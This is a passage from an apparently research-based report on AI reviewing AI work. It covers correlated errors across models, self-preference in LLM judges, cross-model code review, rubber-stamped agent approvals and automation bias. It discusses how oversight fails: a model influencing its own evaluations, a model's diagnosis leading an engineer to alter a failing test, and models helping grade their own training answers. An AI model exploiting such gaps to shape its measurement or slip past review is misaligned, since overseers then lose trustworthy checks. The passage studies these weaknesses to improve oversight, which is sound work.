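Authors may also fail to read their own changes closely. Normally, at least one person understands a change when code review starts, because that person wrote it. But nearly a quarter of respondents said that, at least half the time, an author could not explain or justify part of a change. An interviewee described authors who answered a question about their code with "AI just did this and I left it like that". If the reviewer of such a change relies on a model too, it can pass review without either person having worked out what it does.

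Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they handled AI-written pull requests. Most did not object to AI authorship itself, but wanted an author who could explain the change, had tested it and would maintain it after it was merged. Without such an author, the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning behind the change before judging it. Asking a model to explain the code is a tempting shortcut, but its explanation may repeat the mistake in the code, as with the supplier's revenue.

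### Approving what an agent does

Developers also check individual actions when an agent asks for permission to run a command or open a file. These actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a later code review would not reveal them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

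Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey platform, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general. It also measures inattention, since these developers were not asking another model whether to click "approve". The finding is relevant because it separates reviewing code from examining what agents did along the way, which an organisation might count as a single check. A company could have excellent records of code review even if nobody examined its agents' actions.

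### Paid raters

AI developers also pay people to judge what their models produce. During training, a rater might see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer collects many such choices and trains the model to give the kind of answers that raters preferred. Raters also grade answers in tests, and the developer can check an automated grader against their scores.

Developers pay raters for judgements from outside the model. A rater who pastes the two answers they are comparing into a chatbot and submits its choice reports a model's preference as a human one. If the chatbot runs on the model in training, that model is helping to grade its own answers. Many raters earn a fixed sum per task, so using a chatbot to answer faster raises their hourly pay.

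The best-known estimate of AI use among crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, dates from 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% used an LLM. In a later experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the rate at around 30%. They roughly halved it by asking workers not to use LLMs and by making LLMs harder to use, for instance by blocking copy and paste.

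Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed research participants on an online platform for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, and 34% said they had used an LLM to help answer open-ended questions. The similarity to the 2023 estimates is partly coincidence, because the earlier studies inferred how many workers used a model on one particular task, while in the 2025 survey people reported their own past behaviour.

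All three figures concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Raters may be less tempted to delegate a choice between two answers because it takes less work, although checking a long technical answer can take longer than writing a short summary. Delegated ratings are also harder to detect, because a text detector can analyse a summary's wording, but a click shows only which answer was chosen, not who chose it.

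Wu and colleagues found signs of AI use while cleaning the data from their own survey, for which participants could receive US$6. In five of the 583 submissions, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. In another, the participant gave identical ratings across five sets of questions, and one written answer began "A strong survey response would be:". These are only the careless cases, so they don't show the overall rate of AI use.

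The researchers also used a model in that screening, asking GPT-5.6 to look for suspicious responses among the 210 that remained after the first round of checks. Using the researchers' protocol, it flagged 14 responses, all of which simpler automated checks had already caught. Using criteria it had drafted independently, it flagged nine, including five new ones. People then examined all 38 flagged responses and excluded seven. The model could add responses to the list for review but could not exclude anyone. A bad response that every check missed would still have got through.

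### Developers that use a model to test itself

When AI companies test a new model, they publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The tests take a great deal of programming and analysis, and the best available assistant for that work is often the model being tested.

Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, to analyse results and to fix problems under time pressure. The company recognised that a model with harmful aims could use such access to influence how its abilities were measured, but did not consider this a significant danger with Opus 4.6.

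Ordinary mistakes could cause trouble even if the model has no such aims. Suppose a model fails a test because it misunderstands the task. An engineer asks the same model to find out why, and it misunderstands the task in the same way and concludes that the test is faulty. If the engineer accepts the diagnosis and changes the test, the failure disappears from the results.

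## Why models make the same mistakes

A second review adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which might happen when an engineer asks a model to explain its own failed test. The second review's value depends on how often each reviewer makes mistakes and how often they make the same ones.

### The cost of a shared error

Suppose a writer gets an item in a report wrong with probability p, and a reviewer misjudges the same item with probability q. If the two fail independently, both fail with probability pq. Otherwise the result also depends on ρ (the Greek letter rho), the correlation between their failures. It is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when the two always fail on the same items. If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, the usual definition of a correlation is

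ρ = [P(both fail) − pq] / √(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Rearranging it gives the probability that an error gets past both readers:

P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If the writer and the reviewer each fail on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of items. A correlation of ρ = 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, so both fail on 5.5%. The reviewer then misses more than half of the writer's mistakes, rather than one in ten, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

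A more accurate reviewer helps less than one might expect. Halving the reviewer's error rate lowers the 5.5% to about 3.8%, while halving the correlation lowers it to about 3.3%.

A similar calculation applies to an editor who collects several reviews. If every pair of reviewers has the same correlation, n reviewers are worth

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. Averaging n independent judgements divides the variance of the error by n, and correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n−1)ρ. Three reviewers at ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth 1.5, and ten are worth 1.8. No number of them is worth more than 1/ρ, which here is two. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, caution that this figure describes lost statistical information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

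### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

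Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so a buyer who picked them for variety would have had no warning that they made the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure they call chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

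CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability, across all questions, that two models give the same answer. It is calculated from the probability each model assigns to each option. Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

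Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its band, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for shared developers and, where they had the data, for similar design and size.

Neither figure can serve as ρ in the formulas above. The 60% covers only questions that both models failed, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. Two models could fail independently, with ρ = 0, and still choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both fail because that option is tempting.

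Tempting options also make pure chance a poor baseline. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead estimate how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects a flat one-in-three baseline because models also favour options in certain positions.

CAPA combines how often two models fail together with how often they then give the same wrong answer, but the formula needs these kept separate. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on four-option questions and give the same answer 90% of the time. Their CAPA is 0.46. If they always choose the same wrong answer when both fail, they fail together on 5% of questions and ρ is 0.44. If they never choose the same wrong answer, they fail together on 10% of questions and ρ is 1. The second pair fails together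 more often, but anyone who compared their answers would see them disagree each time.

### Correlations measured in 2026

Hossain and colleagues measured ρ by asking models to pick the better of two answers and checking their choices against trusted labels. On 400 pairs from a test set called RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). By the formula, two such models would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

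Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers on questions with checkable answers. The last column of the table shows the result of the effective-number formula for three models at each average correlation.

| Models | Task | Average ρ | Three are worth | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models | Choosing the better answer | 0.20 | 2.1 | Hossain and colleagues |
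| Three Gemini models | Choosing the better answer | 0.42 | 1.6 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 15 models, nine developers | Mixed, mostly easy questions | 0.46 | 1.6 | Chen |
| 15 models, nine developers | Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.38 | 1.7 | Chen |

The ρ of 0.5 in the worked example is therefore realistic for recent leading models, at least on tasks like these. It is less certain for the analyst's report because the models in both studies all did the same task, whereas a reviewer reads a finished draft, which may make a mistake easier to spot or more persuasive. When the same model writes and reviews the draft, self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own text, could raise the correlation further.

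Leading and small models shared few errors in the study by Hossain and colleagues, with an average correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. A leading model paired with a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. However, the small model would also wrongly dispute about a third of the leading model's correct answers, and a human reviewer might soon start ignoring its objections.

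Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 17 wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, while an estimate based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. If the result holds, some errors would go undetected no matter how many AI reviewers were added.

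*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures probably overstate the difference between models and people. An event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation for any group of forecasters, and the human range comes from earlier research.

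### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and accepts the output that most of them produce. If the versions fail independently, two rare failures should almost never coincide. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two such programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, comparing their outputs.

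Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before being run on a million more.

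Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times the roughly 126 such tests expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. But the experiment covered only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim the result would hold for every program.

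In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They gave the original specification to coding agents running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

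Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But over half of the single-program failures came from one bad version, which two sound ones can outvote. Just under a third of the possible groups of three still failed on some tests, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each, with a maximum of 419. Voting removed isolated mistakes but did little about the most common one. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

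*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. A reviewer who rewords the question and asks the same model again may therefore gain very little independence.

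Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. Many that failed different tests had the same flaw. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. Reviews could similarly list different symptoms of one misunderstanding that none of them identifies.

### Do better models share more errors?

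The two 2025 studies suggest that more capable models are more likely to make the same mistakes, and the higher correlations among leading models in 2026 are consistent with this. Accuracy on the task may not be the reason. On a second test set, about safety, the GPT, Claude and Grok models were only slightly more accurate than the small open models (71% against 65%), but the correlation between their errors was twice as high.

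Other 2026 results suggest the opposite. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common sense and found the most overlap among weaker open models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. But the paper's measure divides the number of items that both models fail by the number that at least one fails, so weak models look similar even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two models whose failures are independent would score 67% if each failed 80% of items, but 5% if each failed 10%.

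Nogueira and colleagues adjusted for the number of failures and still found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of the other models. They suggest that strong models avoid simple errors that weaker ones share. Most of the other models were weaker, and the study did not include the largest ones. The result may therefore be compatible with the high correlations among leading models, because a strong model can share few errors with weak models and many with its peers.

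### Possible causes

Some problems are hard for both models and people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the two on 160 reasoning problems. People were right 48.7% of the time, about as often as by guessing, on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right. So a second human reviewer would also miss some of the errors that a model misses.

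Difficulty does not seem to fully explain why models make the same mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, using small models' errors to estimate which items were hard, the average correlation between leading models on RewardBench was still about 0.47. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions.

A wrong answer can also be attractive when the question isn't especially hard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The land sale in the analyst's report could mislead models in this way, since a large payment in a company's accounts looks like revenue.

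Shared training data could explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes, since a misconception common in public text could reach all of them. This is plausible, but the studies of correlated errors have not established it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 models tended to err in the same direction on the same estimation questions. It lists similar training text, the construction of the questions, and errors in the answer key as possible causes. Removing suspected key errors changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so the key was not the main cause, but the study could not separate the other two. A convincing test would compare models that differ only in their training data, but commercial models differ in many ways at once.

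Tieman and Markou offer indirect evidence that something in how models produce text contributes to their shared mistakes. They used a compression program to detect shared patterns in the raw text that 38 models wrote in answer to open-ended questions. Models with more similar patterns tended to share more wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest (a correlation of about −0.2 between difference in writing and shared failure), and it doesn't show whether the patterns came from the data, the training method or something else.

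Later training to match preferred answers may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a short round of this training, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly. This is evidence against a simple version of the explanation, but the experiment was too small to rule it out for leading models.

Ambiguous specifications can make separate programmers misread a requirement in the same way, but shared errors also occur without ambiguity. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the 1986 result partly to ambiguity, but Knight and Leveson judged that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or gap in their specification. Ron and colleagues did trace some failures to an ambiguous rule about comparing angles, although the circle mistake was more common. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems with precise instructions, and the programs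 still failed together.

Models from the same developer are measurably more likely to make the same mistakes, though the difference is usually small. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. In Chen's study, the average correlation on easier questions was 0.53 within a developer's family of models and 0.46 across families. On harder questions, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same provider and from different ones. Having another company's model check the analyst's report would probably be better than using the model that wrote it, but the fact that a different company made it is only weak evidence that it will notice the land sale.

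## Whether a model can review its own work

A model that reviews its own draft might rate it too highly or miss the mistakes in it. Researchers have mostly tested these problems separately, by asking models to score or rank answers and by asking them to find or repair errors.

### Telling bias from good judgement

Measuring self-preference, or how far a model overrates its own text, requires some idea of how good the text is. Some early studies only counted how often a model picked its own answer, so a model that wrote the best answers and correctly picked them looked biased.

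Suppose a model and a rival both answer 100 questions, and the model's answer is better on 80 of them. It then judges the pairs without knowing who wrote what, and picks its own answer 85 times. The excess is only five, but it combines two kinds of mistake. The model might have picked its own answer in 7 of the 20 cases it should have lost, and rejected it in 2 of the 80 it should have won. In general,

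bias = (1 − a)u − a(1 − r)

where a is the share of comparisons that the model's answer deserves to win, u is how often it picks its own answer when it deserves to lose, and r is how often it does so when it deserves to win. Here a is 0.8, u is 0.35 and r is 0.975, which gives 0.07 − 0.02, or 0.05.

Even u measures more than bias, because a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it and choose almost at random. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checking how often the judge picks the replacement. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

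They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the original method remained. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries a 47–49% chance of winning, but it gave other models' inferior summaries an even higher chance. The bias persisted on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of the models were old by 2026, and the larger ones tended to keep more of their bias.

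*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of a model's answers can distort measurements of its bias towards its own family. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from all four. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other three judges did (62.0% against 54.4% for Qwen's answers, and 49.7% against 42.1% for Yi's). Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others hides this similarity. By that measure, the Qwen judge appears to have a large bias (62.0% against 46.0%) and the Yi judge appears to have none (49.7% against 50.1%).

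After this correction, judges from all four families favored answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. No judge saw its own answers, so the preference was for answers from other models in its family. Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. The judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per word fragment, and allowing for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Answer order was a bigger problem for anyone using such a judge, because swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

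### Results after correcting for quality

The clearest recent evidence of self-preference comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, they measured self-preference as the average rank from the seven other models minus the rank from the model that wrote it.

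All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons with a rival, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked its answers highly. The two Qwen models seldom picked their own answers as winners but still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

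The names were hidden, so recognising a label cannot explain the result. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the names visible, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding which model wrote a report is therefore unlikely to make that model an impartial reviewer of it.

The other models' opinions are the standard of quality here, because the planned review by physicians was incomplete. Any one judge could be right about its own answer and the other seven wrong. But the eight judges can't all be right about their own answers, because the ranking has only eight places and, taken together, the places they gave themselves were better than eight answers can share.

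Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a test or a text contains no commas. Among tests that programs failed, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to wrongly pass its own code than code from unrelated models. That ratio makes the problem look larger than it is, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8, and two of the twelve judges, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 235B, showed no sign of bias on code. On the writing rules, only two judges had a statistically clear bias. Taking the majority verdict of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

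A model can also approve its own faulty code without favouring it, by misreading the problem the same way twice. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical questions about images. All six models tested accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was. *Verification Mirage* lists both shared blind spots and answer style as possible reasons. The remedy depends on the reason, because rewording the analyst's report might reduce a preference for familiar style but would not stop the model from mistaking the land sale for revenue.

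One experiment removed the models' own wording and found almost no bias toward their own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then score their own and one another's choices. Seven gave their own choices higher average scores. After excluding two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores, and adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, the average advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. This is compatible with the medical result if self-preference works mainly through style. The task also involved no factual mistakes that a judge could overlook.

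Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "your own selection" label raised the average score from about 4.5 to 4.9, whoever had made the selection. In the medical study, by contrast, visible names slightly reduced the bias, perhaps because a product name identifies the work as the model's own less plainly. A reviewer who asks a model to check "your draft" also labels the work as the model's own, but can avoid this by pasting the report into a new conversation without comment.

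### Fixing a draft or breaking it

A model that overrates its draft might still find the mistake in it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming-contest problems, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewing its own drafts and the other's. The reviewing model saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests then graded that program.

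| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failing programs, which is strong evidence that a model's review of its own work can be useful. Opus repaired 26 of the same 33. The number of passing programs after each review differed by only six, which may be due to chance.

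GPT-5.5 was a worse reviewer of Opus's programs than Opus itself. Ten of the programs failed, and each reviewer fixed three of them, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 programs that already worked, while Opus broke three. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding running medians with one that failed.

The gains may overstate how well the models find errors. A reviewer that must return a whole program can solve the problem from scratch without noticing what was wrong with the draft. Opus scored slightly higher when it wrote the program alone (91.4%) than when it started from a GPT-5.5 draft (89.7%). One of its fixes only removed formatting marks that had prevented the testing software from reading the program. Xiang and colleagues do not say how many of the other fixes were like that.

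The damage fits a wider tendency of models to find fault with correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement. On one set of programs, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct ones when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. In nearly half of the mistaken rejections across all five models, the model claimed a logic error, and in 14.1% it cited a requirement that did not exist. These models are older than those in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, but the result is a reason for caution when a reviewer asks a model for a list of problems, because six plausible comments on the analyst's report are weak evidence that it has six faults.

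In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the right answer from its own candidates less often than a method based on agreement among other models did. This was true on all seven sets of test questions. But the study compared several models with one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a model reviewing itself.

### Two reviews of planted errors

An organisation that can run two AI reviews might use the writer's model for both or bring in another model. Song compared these options using 30 Korean texts: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then looked for the errors.

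A single review by GPT-5.4 found 38–40% of the errors on average, and one by Claude in a new conversation found 27%. But GPT-5.4 also raised more false alarms, and the two did not differ significantly on a score that combines errors found with the accuracy of the findings (about 32% for GPT-5.4 and 29% for Claude). Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, found only 20–24% of the errors and scored no better than Claude. Asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation gave the lowest score, 21.7%.

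In the main comparison, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference is statistically clear, with a confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair on the 29 texts where that comparison was possible, finding 76 of 145 errors to the mixed pair's 82, a difference that could be due to chance. So the mixed pair may have beaten the two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the two models complemented each other.

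The models tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85, while independent reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96. Both models missed the other 65 errors, and by the formula in the previous section, the correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

The results also differed by type of text. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (41% against 37%) but much lower on the tutorials (25% against 42%). The tutorials are closer to the analyst's report, so this may favour using another model to review it, although Song did not test the difference for significance. Different models also raise false alarms of their own. Some outside reviewers objected that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the reviewing model had no information about it.

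Song audited the records of all 900 review sessions before analysing them. The 540 sessions with other models had identifiable records, but the records of the 360 Claude sessions lacked the model's raw output, because the program running the experiment had copied the findings into files. Song excluded one run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so he could not confirm that they came from a review. He also excluded 14 failed sessions with other models that the original scoring had treated as reviews that found nothing. He describes the remaining Claude records as unverified.

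Other weaknesses could also favour the mixed pair. Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in the main comparison in English, but the scoring software looked for matching words in Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The comparison also used Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, while its other two runs found 37 and 29. Most importantly for same-model review, Claude planted these errors on instruction. Finding a fact it deliberately made false is a different task for a model from noticing its own mistake, because it did not misunderstand anything when it made the change.

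### Auditing mistakes the writer really made

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studied natural errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs, and Dong selected 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. These were difficult cases because the visible tests had already filtered out the obvious mistakes. Models then read each program, usually eight times, and decided whether to block it.

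GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company than Haiku, blocked 10.7% of the faulty programs on a single reading. Over eight readings, it blocked 30.0% of them at least once, but it also blocked 16.0% of a sample of correct programs at least once. Haiku's eight readings of its own work caught 12.7 percentage points fewer faulty programs than Terra's (confidence interval 0.9 to 25.0 points). Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Haiku's developer, blocked only 4 of the 110 faulty programs, compared with Terra's 33.

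Dong cautions against reading this as a strong case for changing vendor. Sonnet made many criticisms but seldom rated them serious enough to block a program. Counting every criticism, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and Terra 34.5%, although Sonnet also flagged more of the correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%). The software also ran the Claude models on a setting that made them give almost the same answer each time, so rereading helped them much less. After one reading, the gap between Terra and Sonnet was 10.1 points instead of 26.4.

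The auditor's instructions also changed the results in a smaller test. With one extra sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the auditor flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs, up from 10. Some errors may have been impossible for any reviewer to catch. Of 57 faulty programs that the first three auditing models all missed, two AI raters thought that 44 depended on something the written requirement did not settle. One of the raters, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of those three auditors, so it was partly explaining its own misses.

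Dong also compared an AI auditor with ordinary software that traces each number in a scientific report back to its source. The software caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own records, but none of the 25 in which the same false figure appeared throughout. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, mostly by redoing the calculation. The land sale would also pass a tracing check, since the figure in the analyst's report matches the accounts. Redoing the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake either, because it lies in what the company counted as revenue.

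The study depended heavily on AI reviewing AI. Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote it up under Dong's direction, and no person rated any of the results. GPT-6 Astra reviewed every report, including those that measured its own auditing. In one part of the project, the auditors read the wrong programs 384 times. The automated checks passed and Astra did not catch the mistake. Claude caught it while reading a rating sheet, when it noticed that a program that was supposed to give a wrong answer had given the right one.

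### Experiments without a human reviewer

These experiments partly justify the reviewer's decision to paste the analyst's report into the model that wrote it. A model can catch real errors in its own work, especially when the first draft was careless. Another company's model is worth trying if it also reviews well, but a weaker one may add little or make good work worse.

None of the experiments included a person who asked a model for a review and passed the answer on. The researchers wrote the instructions, supplied the whole text and scored the model's answers. At work, the reviewer decides what to ask and how much background to give. He might delete an important comment because he did not understand it, or keep a false one because it sounded expert. He might also know the supplier well enough to question the extra revenue.

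## What the human adds after consulting a model

A reviewer who has consulted a model can still contribute before signing by reading the work and the model's answer, verifying the answer's claims, and overruling the model where it is wrong.

The reviewer can fail at any of these steps. He may read the model's six comments but not the analyst's report. If he skims the comments too, he may send the analyst a false one under his own name. He may check a comment only by asking the same model whether it is right. Or he may read the accounts, feel uneasy about the supplier's growth, and drop the point because the model didn't raise it.

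### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes how it leads to commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Missing the land sale would be an omission error, so the experiments on wrong advice described below, which mostly test commission errors, apply to it only indirectly.

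Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure how far advice moves a person's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who estimates 20%, hears 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average.

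In one experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's predictions. The AI improved their overall accuracy, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate after seeing wrong advice. The AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Some of the reversals might have happened anyway, because experts don't always give the same estimate twice.

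### How often people follow a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot set up to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Participants consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it and it gave the wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

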